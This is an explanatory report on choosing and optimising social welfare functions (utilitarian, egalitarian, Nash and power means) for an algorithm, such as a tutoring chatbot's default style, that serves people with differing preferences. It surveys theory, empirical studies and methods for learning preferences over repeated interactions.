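# Optimising an algorithm for different social welfare functions, with known preferences and with preferences learned over repeated interactions

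## One algorithm serving people who want different things

Many algorithms make one choice for a large number of people. A chatbot has a default way of answering, a streaming service has a front page, and a health authority may use software to plan when schools should close. The people affected rarely agree about what they want, so any behaviour suits some of them better than others. To say which behaviour is best, a designer needs a social welfare function, which is a rule that combines everyone's gains and losses into one number. Maximising the average benefit, for example, may neglect a minority that maximising the worst-off person's benefit would protect.

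The best behaviour also depends on who is in the population. A designer who knows what fraction of people want what faces an optimisation problem. Without that knowledge, the algorithm has to learn about people from their responses while it serves them. Song, Shahkar and colleagues posed the question in this form in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (November 2025), which studies algorithms that narrow many options down to a few for people to pick from. They noted that their welfare results assume perfect knowledge of the distribution of preferences, which real algorithms almost certainly lack, and proposed studying algorithms that must learn preferences over multiple interactions.

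### Types, shares and options

A person type is a group of people who have the same utilities over the options, where a utility is a number for how good an option is for a person. The share of a type, written p, is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, and the shares add up to 1. The distribution of preferences is the list of types with their utilities and shares. Knowing the distribution is not enough to determine a particular person's type. For example, an algorithm can have the correct figure that 70% of its users prefer proofs to worked examples and still be unable to determine which the current user prefers.

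Adding or comparing utilities across people requires the substantial assumption that they share a common scale, so that 0.6 for one person means as much as 0.6 for another. Song and colleagues make the stronger assumption that any two people value their favourite option equally, their second favourite equally, and so on. In their model, people can therefore differ in what they like but not in how picky they are, which the researchers concede is probably untrue of real populations.

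For example, a tutoring chatbot needs a default style for a mathematics course. Type A users want proofs (option x), type B users want worked examples (option y), and option z mixes the two styles.

| | Share | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Type B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each type of person gets no value from the other type's favourite. The mixture gives both types some value, but not much more than half of what they would get from their own favourites.

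The algorithm can also use a lottery, which picks among the options at random with stated probabilities. This allows compromises that no single option offers. If the chatbot uses x half of the time and z the other half, type A's expected utility (the average over many draws) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and type B's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The algorithm can also show a menu, a small set of options from which the person picks. If the chatbot offers both x and y, and everyone picks correctly, each type takes its favourite and there is no conflict. Menus become a problem when there are more favourites than places on the menu, or when people are noisy choosers, meaning that they sometimes fail to pick the option that is best for them. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller, Alice, who picks the best of three routes only nine times in ten, because she sometimes mistakes the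 second-best route for the best. If a navigation app drops the second-best route and shows her the other two, she always picks correctly.

### Three welfare functions

Three social welfare functions recur in the literature. The n types have shares p₁, …, pₙ and get utilities u₁, …, uₙ from the algorithm's behaviour.

- Utilitarian welfare is the average utility: p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.
- Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off type: min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).
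- Nash welfare is the geometric mean: u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × … × uₙ^pₙ, for utilities that are not negative.

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) give all three in this weighted form and treat them as members of one family, the power means. They also point out that the weights drop out of the egalitarian formula. A type that makes up 1% of the population therefore counts as much as one that makes up 99%, whereas it would barely affect the average. The geometric mean lies between the two, because it still depends on each type's share but is zero if any type is at zero.

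The lottery between x and z gives the two types expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.25. Its utilitarian welfare is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.635, its egalitarian welfare is 0.25, and its Nash welfare is 0.8^0.7 × 0.25^0.3, or about 0.56. A fair coin toss between x and y gives both types an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 on all three. The lottery between x and z therefore scores higher than the coin toss on utilitarian and Nash welfare but lower on egalitarian welfare. Over all possible lotteries, each of the three functions has a different optimum. Because the formulas take expected utilities as inputs, the coin toss counts as equal treatment even though one type ends up with everything and the other with nothing.

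Authors define Nash welfare differently. Endriss (2008), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, a set of university lecture slides, defines it as the product of everyone's utilities. In a population of 100 people, 70 of type A and 30 of type B, that product is u_A^70 × u_B^30. Its hundredth root, the geometric mean, is u_A^0.7 × u_B^0.3, which matches the formula above. Taking a root never changes which of two numbers is larger, so the same behaviour maximises both. However, they differ a great deal as measures of how much welfare an algorithm has lost. If all 100 people have a utility of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5, while the product is below 10⁻³⁰, so almost any loss measured by the product looks negligible. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) makes the distinction central, because learning guarantees that hold for the product do not carry over to the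 geometric mean.

### Why the known distribution comes first

The task is first to find the best behaviour when the distribution is known, and then to learn the distribution. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) follow this order in *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, using the example of a dispatcher who assigns drivers to city regions. They first design a method for a dispatcher who knows how earnings in each region vary, then one for a dispatcher who must learn this while assigning drivers.

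The easier case, in which the algorithm knows the distribution from the start, provides a benchmark for learning. Researchers usually measure learning by regret, the welfare lost during learning compared with that informed algorithm. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) defines regret this way, comparing the learner with a strategy that knows the parameter the learner lacks and picks the best available action in every round. A learning algorithm's score means very little until the informed strategy's performance is known, because a utilitarian welfare of 0.6 might be close to the best achievable or far from it.

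The solution with known preferences also shows what is worth learning, which depends on the welfare function. An algorithm that maximises average welfare needs only the population's mean utility for each option. For egalitarian welfare, it needs to know which types of people exist and what they want, but not exactly how common each type is. Nash welfare depends on both the types' preferences and their shares of the population. The feedback an algorithm needs therefore also depends on the welfare function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes a population that splits evenly when each person compares two answers once. Everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may hold strong and opposite views, and the comparisons look the same in both cases. A designer who wants to avoid polarising outcomes has to tell these populations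 apart before choosing an answer.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment (2024)* similarly separates the statistical task of learning preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them. More data improves the estimate of the shares but does not settle whether the average or the worst-off type should count.

### Three kinds of repeated interaction

"Learning over repeated interactions" can mean several things, depending on who turns up in the next round.

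In one version of the problem, the algorithm draws a new person from the population each round, makes one decision, observes the response and never meets that person again. Baek and Farias use a variant in which people arrive from several groups, each with a fixed probability, and the algorithm can see the group. One of their examples is warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies between patients by up to a factor of ten. Each patient gets only one decision, so a patient given a bad experimental dose bears all the harm, while later patients benefit from what the algorithm learned. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) treats everyone who arrives as the society and measures welfare by the geometric mean of their expected rewards. In that model each option is equally good for everyone, so inequality comes only from when people arrive. When people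 have different types, it also comes from differences in taste.

In some settings, the same people are present throughout and every decision affects all of them, as when colleagues share an office with one thermostat. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) studies this case. Each choice gives every member a reward, which may differ from person to person, and the algorithm seeks a fair lottery over the options because there may be no option that everyone considers best. If the algorithm alternates between x and y, someone who loses in one round can also gain in the next, which is impossible for one-off visitors.

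**The same person returning.** The algorithm meets one person many times and can gradually work out which type they belong to. In practice, new people often keep arriving too. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) models a chatbot whose users arrive one after another from an unknown population. Each user asks a short series of questions (24 in the main tests) and, for each question, picks between two answers in different styles. The user's tastes stay fixed during the session, and the user never returns after it ends. The algorithm learns about each user during their session, and what it learns about the population across sessions gives it a better starting guess for the next user.

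Whether an algorithm serves the same people repeatedly or one-off visitors affects the welfare calculation as well as the learning. If it serves the same people, a designer can add up what each person receives over time and apply the welfare function to the totals. One-off visitors don't accumulate totals, so later decisions can't even out what they receive.

### What personalisation can and cannot remove

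If the algorithm could recognise each person's type and treat people separately, there would be no conflict to resolve. In the example, every A would get x, every B would get y, everyone would have a utility of 1, and all three welfare functions would be at their maximum. Song and colleagues mention this as the limiting case of perfect personalisation. Some researchers think designers should aim for it. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports this aim and describes several technical methods, from numerical profiles of each user to models that adapt after a few examples.

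Some decisions, however, cannot be made separately for each person. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, which helped medically vulnerable people but probably did much more harm than good to pupils and parents. A school cannot be open for one family and closed for its neighbour, so this conflict would remain even with perfect knowledge of every person.

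The small amount of data per person is another limit. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people judge language models' answers. It removes participants with too few conversations, which leaves 1,287 people with an average of six each. The paper's other dataset, of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, has about 3,750 comparisons per person but only 40 people, and the experimenters cut each person's training data to 150 comparisons or fewer to imitate realistic conditions.

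The evidence on how much a few answers can reveal is mixed. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a personalised reward model, which scores answers by how much a given person would like them. Its accuracy was about 60% with one earlier comparison per person, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference. Puech and colleagues tested a chatbot that must always show two different answers, which makes some regret unavoidable. Compared with showing random pairs of styles, it removed 44% to 48% of the remaining regret, a little over half of what a reference method achieved with each user's best-fitting parameters from the first question onward. The "students" using the chatbot were language models playing a role, so the figures for real people could be better or worse.

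Personalising from little data does not remove the population problem either. Halpern and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a separate model for each user when each supplies so little data, and they describe methods that instead place all users in a common space and estimate each user's position. These methods need good information about the population before they can infer much about a new user. The method of Puech and colleagues also works this way, starting with a guess about each user based on earlier users' sessions.

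Many systems use one model for everyone. In the standard training procedure, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a single reward model to all the comparisons, which amounts to treating disagreement as noise around a common truth. *PerSPL* (2026) also observes that most reward models pool everybody's judgements. A developer can tailor a shared model's answers by giving it a user's stated wishes or past conversations, without changing the model itself. But a user with no history still gets a default that someone has to choose.

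There are also reasons not to personalise fully, even where it is feasible. Halpern and colleagues mention that it risks narrowing what people read and reinforcing the views they already hold. Song and colleagues add that matching an algorithm closely to someone whose choices are noisy can leave that person worse off, because an algorithm helps most when it does not repeat the person's own mistakes.

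## Choosing the welfare function

Maximising the average, the geometric mean or the minimum can lead to different defaults, so a designer has to choose one and justify the choice. Economists and philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1950s, mostly with taxes and public services in mind. More recently, psychologists and AI researchers have asked the public what they think.

### One formula with one parameter

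The power means, the family to which all three functions belong, share one formula. With shares p₁, …, pₙ and positive utilities u₁, …, uₙ, it is

M(r) = (p₁u₁^r + p₂u₂^r + … + pₙuₙ^r)^(1/r)

The parameter r determines how much extra weight goes to people who get little. At r = 1, the formula is the average. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches 0, u^r is approximately 1 + r ln u, and M(r) approaches the geometric mean. As r approaches negative infinity, the smallest utility produces by far the largest term in the sum, so M(r) approaches the minimum.

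Two behaviours of the tutoring chatbot show the effect. The mixed style z gives utilities of 0.6 to type A and 0.5 to type B, while an even lottery between proofs (x) and z gives expected utilities of 0.8 to type A and 0.25 to type B.

| r | Mixed style z | Even lottery between x and z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.568 | 0.564 |
| −1 | 0.566 | 0.482 |
| −5 | 0.557 | 0.318 |
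| −∞ (egalitarian) | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The lottery scores higher when r is above roughly 0.05, and z scores higher below that. The parameter also determines how much more, if at all, a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. A small gain for someone at 0.25 counts the same as an equal gain for someone at 0.8 if r = 1, but 3.2 times as much if r = 0 and about ten times as much if r = −1.

Pardeshi and colleagues defend the power-mean family by citing earlier proofs that only power means satisfy a set of reasonable conditions. One condition is scale invariance, under which multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The conditions do not determine the exponent r, so the designer still has to choose it. Values above 1 favour people who are already well off.

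### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for r = 1 is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- Society, or a designer acting for it, also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility of its own.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, the weights are positive.

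The third premise means that social welfare depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If two lotteries are mixed half and half, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two lotteries, and by the second premise the same holds for society. Only a linear function of the individual utilities always preserves averages in this way.

Nash welfare fails this test. In the tutoring example, x and y each have a Nash welfare of 0, because each leaves one type with nothing. A coin toss between them should then also be worth 0 to society, but its Nash welfare is 0.5.

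The theorem does not imply that everyone's weight should be equal. Under expected-utility theory, a designer can multiply one person's utilities by ten and still describe that person's choices correctly, but this would divide their weight by ten. Equal weights require a common scale, which the theorem does not supply. Amartya Sen also questioned whether utilities inferred from choices between lotteries measure how well off people are.

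Even so, the theorem is influential in work on AI. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it to justify average utility as the target for training a language model on many people's judgements.

### Fairness before and after a lottery

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's second premise, that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose that types A and B are equally common and that only x and y are available. Utilitarian welfare is 0.5 for x, for y and for a coin toss between them, so it ranks all three equally. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives B a chance that choosing x does not. The premise rules this out because, if x and y are equally good, replacing x with y on one side of the coin cannot make a difference.

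Egalitarian and Nash welfare fit Diamond's view when a designer calculates them from expected utilities, because both are 0.5 for the toss and 0 for x.

Harsanyi's supporters can reply that a designer who prefers tossing the coin to choosing x seems to have the same reason to toss again if it lands on x, and so on without end. After such a toss, A has everything and B has nothing, just as if the designer had chosen x outright. Diamond's supporters can answer that B has already had a fair chance, and that a designer may take this into account.

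Another reply is to count the fairness of procedures as part of people's utilities. Losing a fair toss may be less bad for B than losing without having had a chance. Utilitarian welfare can then favour the toss without breaking any of Harsanyi's premises. But the designer has to know how people value procedures as well as results, which is harder to measure.

A designer could also calculate welfare after the draw and average over the possible draws. This respects the second premise, but it can go against everybody's wishes. One type gets nothing however the coin lands, so the toss has an egalitarian welfare of 0 under this method. An option that gave both types 0.4 for certain would rank higher, even though both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

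The disagreement matters most for one-off decisions. If an algorithm makes a new random draw thousands of times for the same people, each person's average utility will be close to their expected utility, so fairness before and after the draws will nearly coincide.

### Rawls and the worst-off

Harsanyi also argued for the average with a thought experiment in which people choose a rule for society without knowing who they will be. They give themselves an equal chance of being each member and maximise their expected utility. Someone who might be any user of the tutoring chatbot has a 70% chance of being type A, so their expected utility equals the utilitarian welfare. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) compares this thought experiment with a similar one by the philosopher John Rawls.

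Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", but concluded that they would protect the worst-off. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out his principles, which put equal basic liberties first. They then allow inequalities only if these come with positions open to all under fair conditions and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Economists simplified this to maximising the minimum utility, but Rawls measured advantage by goods such as rights and income.

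The main question is how to choose without knowing one's position. Rawls thought that people behind the veil had no basis for assigning probabilities and should not gamble with their whole lives. He also thought they had to agree on principles they could still accept if they turned out to be at the bottom.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that guarding against the worst outcome, however unlikely, leads to absurd choices. In his example, a New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash, so a person who always avoids the worst possibility has to take the New York job. Egalitarian welfare similarly depends only on the worst-off users. If 1% of users are the worst off, a gain of 0.001 for them outweighs a loss of 0.4 for the other 99%, as long as the 99% remain better off than the 1%.

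Rawls's argument is stronger for some algorithms than for others. He meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a dispute over whether these include private companies. Choosing a chatbot's default teaching style is very different from the choices he had in mind. Choosing how software allocates housing or medical care is more similar, because the people who do badly may not recover.

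Manski doubts that either thought experiment shows what everyone would agree to. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in a review of Rawls's book that people differ too much, and know too little about each other's lives, for any rule to be fully acceptable to everyone.

### Nash welfare and comparisons between people

The main technical argument for Nash welfare is that it needs less information about how one person's utilities compare with another's. Multiplying all of type B's utilities by 4 multiplies the Nash welfare of every option by the same number, 4^0.3, so the ranking stays the same. The rankings under the other two functions can change, as the mixed style and the lottery show.

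| | z | Lottery | z, with B's utilities × 4 | Lottery, with B's utilities × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.57 | 0.635 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nash | 0.568 | 0.564 | 0.861 | 0.855 |

Utilitarian welfare requires the designer to know whether one person gains more from a change than another loses, but not which of them is better off overall. Egalitarian welfare requires comparing people's levels of welfare, because the designer has to know who is worst off. Ranking these levels is enough when the outcome of each option is certain, but choosing between lotteries also requires knowing how large the differences are.

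Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person, such as what they would have without the algorithm, because the choice of zero can change which option ranks higher. If B's utilities all rise by 1, the utilitarian scores of z and the lottery both rise by 0.3, so their ranking stays the same. The Nash ranking reverses, with 0.79 for z and 0.91 for the lottery. If one type gets zero from every option, Nash welfare is zero for every option and cannot rank them.

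Ignoring the scale of users' utilities protects against exaggeration. If 1% of users have utilities 200 times as large as everyone else's, they outweigh the other 99% in the average, but the factor of 200 does not change which option maximises Nash welfare. Ignoring scale is a drawback when the difference in stakes is real. A medical decision may matter a hundred times more to one patient than to another, and Nash welfare does not account for that.

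People who use the average often set a common scale by convention. Manski describes the quality-adjusted life year, a health measure on which death counts as 0 and a year in perfect health as 1 for everyone. The British body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund uses average valuations on this scale. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. Under their formula, someone who picks one answer over another 88% of the time is assigned twice the utility difference of someone who picks it 73% of the time. The first person may feel more strongly, or may just read the answers more carefully.

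### What people endorse

If theory does not settle the question, a designer might ask which function ordinary people find reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals reduced the cost of a visit, the waiting time or the travel time, or added years of life. In one scenario, the savings per visit, in dollars, were as follows.

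| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The researchers concentrated on scenarios like this one, where the utilitarian sum and the Nash product favour different proposals. Among participants who saw only the numbers, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Among those who saw charts, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product. The 76% was for a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area, so the chart probably didn't push participants towards the product.

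The result without charts is weaker than it looks. In scenarios where the same proposal maximised both the sum and the product, only 42% of answers given without charts matched it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Many of these participants may have found the numbers too hard to follow.

Participants may also have chosen proposal three simply because they like equality, since it has the highest minimum as well as the highest product. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the product with the minimum and with a sum that penalises inequality. Wherever the recommendations differed, participants favoured the product's, whatever the size of the penalty. But the groups were always the same size, so the study doesn't show whether people want a small group to count for less. The weight given to small groups is a major difference between Nash and egalitarian welfare when types have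 different shares.

Moore and colleagues applied both the sum and the product to existing data. The two gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine, a survey about crashes involving self-driving cars. These fractions are small, but they could still amount to many decisions in a widely used system.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested Rawls's thought experiment more directly. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies to play a tree-harvesting game. Each participant played in a group with three bots, which most of the studies presented as people. The four positions in the group ranged from very poor to very rich in trees. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant, either to help the worst-off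 or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the best positions. Some participants knew their position when they chose, and others did not.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times higher behind the veil, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 2.7 to 37.6) because there were only 239 participants. In two larger studies, with about 890 participants each, the odds ratios were 2.6 and 2.2. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant effect in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". The wording of the descriptions may therefore account for some of the effect, although the fifth study was also small.

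The participants later moved to new positions and chose again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose from that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

Attitudes to risk explained little of what people chose behind the veil, although Harsanyi treated that choice as a problem of risk. In the first study, they accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while references to fairness in people's own explanations accounted for 51%. This suggests that many participants were not simply protecting themselves against ending up in a bad position. But the study offered only two principles, so it can't show whether people would have preferred something in between. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value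 of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said it was not yet known whether the results would hold in other cultures and for other uses of AI.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants decided whether to harm one person or spread a larger total harm over a group. They spread the harm in 59% of trials, which favours the worst-off person over the lowest total. Moore and colleagues, however, cite two earlier studies in which participants preferred maximising the total to maximising the minimum. Weidinger and colleagues mention laboratory groups that chose a guaranteed minimum and then as much as possible above it.

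People seem to dislike leaving anyone with almost nothing, but many also care about the total. Nash welfare, or another intermediate value of r, fits these preferences better than either extreme. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on short tasks with invented stakes.

### Learning the function from past decisions

A designer could also infer the welfare function from someone whose judgement they trust, such as an experienced public health official. Pardeshi and colleagues study how much data this takes. They assume the learner knows each person's utilities for every option, and the official's judgements follow a power mean with an unknown r. The weights on individuals may be known or unknown.

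They consider two learning tasks. In one, the official gives each option a numerical welfare score. In the other, the official only says which of two options is better, which is closer to what records of real decisions contain. In the tutoring example, an official who prefers the mixed style to the lottery has an r below about 0.05, and further comparisons narrow the range.

The number of judgements needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of people affected, d, as follows.

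| | Known weights | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | Does not grow with d | d log d |
| Comparisons | log d | d log d |

When the weights are known, the learner only has to estimate r. This is easy with scores, because an option's power mean never falls as r rises. Comparisons can be less clear, because the official's preference between two options may switch more than once as r changes. The number of possible switches is limited, though, which keeps the data requirement down to log d. When the weights are unknown, the learner also has to estimate a separate number for almost every person, and the data requirement grows accordingly.

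If the official gives the wrong answer with probability ρ, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of answers are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

Pardeshi and colleagues ran experiments using utilities that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved in a US food donation service, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. They picked a value of r and random weights, generated noisy judgements, and tried to recover r and the weights from those judgements. The estimates improved with more data and less noise. The estimated r varied more when the judgements were comparisons, possibly because changes in r have little effect on the answers when r is negative. If so, it may be hard to tell a moderately egalitarian official from a strongly egalitarian one.

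The experiments used simulated judgements, so they show that the method can recover a power mean when the judgements are based on one. They don't show that real officials decide this way. The method also assumes that everyone's utilities are already known, and learning them is a separate problem.

### Why case-by-case questions can hide a concern for equality

The comparisons in that work show the official how each option affects everyone. Many surveys instead ask about a single case, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that the answers may reveal nothing about a concern for equality, however many questions people answer.

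Their simplest example has two recipients, a and b, and two goods that are equally valuable to both. A rule has to give each good to one recipient. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one good, and doesn't mind who gets which. A survey asks the egalitarian who should get the first good. The egalitarian would answer b if the second good goes to a, and a if it goes to b. The survey doesn't say where the second good goes, so the reasons for answering a and b are equally strong and cancel out.

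Flanigan and Si prove that a priority of this kind can't be detected from people's answers if people give no special weight to any particular guess about what the rule does in other cases. Adding or removing the priority then changes only how random the answers look, which a learner can't distinguish from ordinary noise. Even with unlimited data, the learner can't rule out any weight on equality from zero up to, but not including, total weight.

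This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that someone puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping family, and that a is a relative. The concern for equality cancels out, so the small preference for family determines every answer. A standard learner therefore infers that the person cares only about family, and gives both goods to a. This rule scores 0.1 by the person's own weights, while giving each recipient one good would score 0.95.

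In other cases the answers contain some evidence, but a standard learner draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose someone thinks *a* should get slightly more than half of the goods over time. In Flanigan and Si's model, this person leans towards *a* in every case, so the learner infers that *a* should get everything.

These results concern a model of how people answer, and a survey can avoid the problem by giving people the missing information. An egalitarian who knows who gets the second good can answer the question about the first. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using those answers to interpret their others. A designer could also show people the complete results of two rules, including the utility of every type, and ask which rule is better.

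## Finding the best decision when the distribution is known

Once a designer has chosen a welfare function and knows each type's utilities and share of the population, they can calculate the best behaviour. The tutoring chatbot example is small enough to solve by hand. Type A users, 70% of the population, get a utility of 1 from proofs (x), 0 from worked examples (y) and 0.6 from the mixed style (z). Type B users, the other 30%, get 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively.

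### Solving the example

The average utility is 0.7 for x, 0.3 for y and 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 for z. A utilitarian designer therefore makes proofs (x) the default, which gives type B a utility of 0.

The worst-off type gets 0 under x, 0 under y and 0.5 under z. If the chatbot has to use a single style, an egalitarian designer picks z.

A lottery can do better. The only lotteries worth considering mix z with x or z with y, because any lottery that includes both x and y can be improved for type A without hurting type B. Using x once and y once gives each type a total of 1, whereas using z twice gives type A 1.2 and type B 1. The designer can therefore keep replacing such pairs with z until either x or y is gone.

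Type B is worse off than type A under z, so the egalitarian designer mixes in some y, type B's favourite. If the chatbot uses z with probability q and y otherwise, type A's expected utility is 0.6q and type B's is 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q. Lowering q hurts type A and helps type B, so the lower of the two utilities is highest when they are equal. This happens at q = 10/11, where each type gets 6/11, or about 0.545.

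For Nash welfare, the designer starts from z and asks whether a little x is worth adding. Moving one percentage point of probability from z to x raises A's utility by about 0.67% and lowers B's by 1%. The geometric mean weights these percentage changes by the types' shares, which gives a gain of 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47 against a loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The move is worthwhile, and so are further moves until the two sides balance. If a is the probability of x, they balance when

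0.7 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4a) = 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.5 − 0.5a)

The solution is a = 1/4, so the chatbot uses proofs a quarter of the time and the mixed style otherwise. This gives type A an expected utility of 0.70 and type B 0.375. The Nash welfare is 0.580, compared with 0.568 for always using the mixed style.

The egalitarian and Nash solutions therefore depart from z in opposite directions. The same method works for other values of the power-mean exponent r.

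| r | Best lottery | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | x | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 53% x, 47% z | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 0 (Nash) | 25% x, 75% z | 0.70 | 0.375 |
| −1 | 8% x, 92% z | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| −3 | z | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 4% y, 96% z | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| −∞ (egalitarian) | 9% y, 91% z | 0.545 | 0.545 |

The mixed style is the best choice on its own for any exponent r between about −4.6 and −2.4, so a designer who knows that r is in this range does not need to determine its exact value.

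### When a lottery helps

A lottery can't achieve higher utilitarian welfare than the best single option. Its average utility is a weighted average of the options' scores, so it can't exceed the highest score. It does equally well only when it chooses among options tied for the highest score.

The minimum and the geometric mean behave differently because one option can make up for another's weaknesses, as in the coin toss between x and y. These functions are concave, meaning that a mixture of options scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores, weighted by the same probabilities. This holds for every power mean with r at or below 1. Concavity does not guarantee that mixing improves the score, as the row for r = −3 shows.

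The advantage disappears if the designer calculates welfare after each draw and averages the results. The egalitarian lottery then has a welfare of 0.5 when it picks z and 0 when it picks y, for an average of about 0.455, which is worse than the 0.5 from always using z. Under this convention, no lottery beats the best single option, whichever welfare function the designer uses.

Song and colleagues found a related pattern for algorithms that offer menus. In their model, an algorithm that maximises utilitarian welfare is always noiseless, meaning it ranks the options the same way every time. But in some populations only a noisy algorithm can achieve uplift, their condition that every type does better with the algorithm than when choosing alone.

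### Larger problems

With thousands of types and options, a designer needs a computer, but the problems remain manageable. The egalitarian problem is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For the chatbot, with q_x, q_y and q_z as the probabilities of the three styles, it is:

- Maximise t
- subject to q_x + 0.6q_z ≥ t (type A gets at least t)
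- and q_y + 0.5q_z ≥ t (type B gets at least t)
- with q_x + q_y + q_z = 1 and no negative probabilities.

The extra variable t stands for the utility of the worst-off type. Each further type adds one constraint and each further option adds one variable, but the shares do not appear in the problem.

For Nash welfare, the designer maximises the logarithm of the geometric mean,

p₁ ln U₁ + p₂ ln U₂ + … + pₙ ln Uₙ

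where Uᵢ is type i's expected utility under the lottery. The probabilities again have to add up to 1. This is a concave programme, so a lottery that no small change can improve is the best lottery overall. Software can therefore start anywhere and keep making small improvements without getting stuck at an inferior solution.

A proposed Nash solution is also simple to check. Each option's score is the average, weighted by each type's share, of the type's utility from that option divided by its utility under the lottery. The lottery is optimal if no option scores above 1. In the example, x scores 0.7 × 1/0.7 = 1, z scores 0.7 × 0.6/0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5/0.375 = 1, and y scores 0.3 × 1/0.375 = 0.8. This means that no switch from the Nash solution can produce a positive average percentage gain. For instance, if the decision switched entirely to y, type A would lose all its utility and type B would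 gain 167%, an average change of −20%.

With n types, there is always an optimal lottery that uses at most n options, however many are available. A utilitarian never needs more than one option.

### Egalitarian welfare as a reweighted average

Any egalitarian optimum also maximises a weighted average, though the weights usually differ from the population shares. In the example, the weights are 5/11 for type A and 6/11 for type B, so x scores 5/11, while y and z both score 6/11.

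We can use these weights to prove that the egalitarian lottery is optimal. Under any lottery, the worst-off type's utility can't exceed a weighted average of the two types' utilities. With these weights, that average is at most 6/11, so the worst-off type's utility is also at most 6/11. The lottery between z and y reaches this bound. Linear programming theory guarantees that such weights exist for any finite list of types and options. They are the weights that minimise the highest achievable average.

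Even with the weights from this result, software that maximises averages may not choose the egalitarian lottery. Under the weights 5/11 and 6/11, the lottery ties with y alone, which leaves type A with nothing. If type A's weight is slightly too high, the software picks z, and if it is slightly too low, the software picks y. A designer can use the weights to identify which options belong in the lottery, but still has to work out their probabilities.

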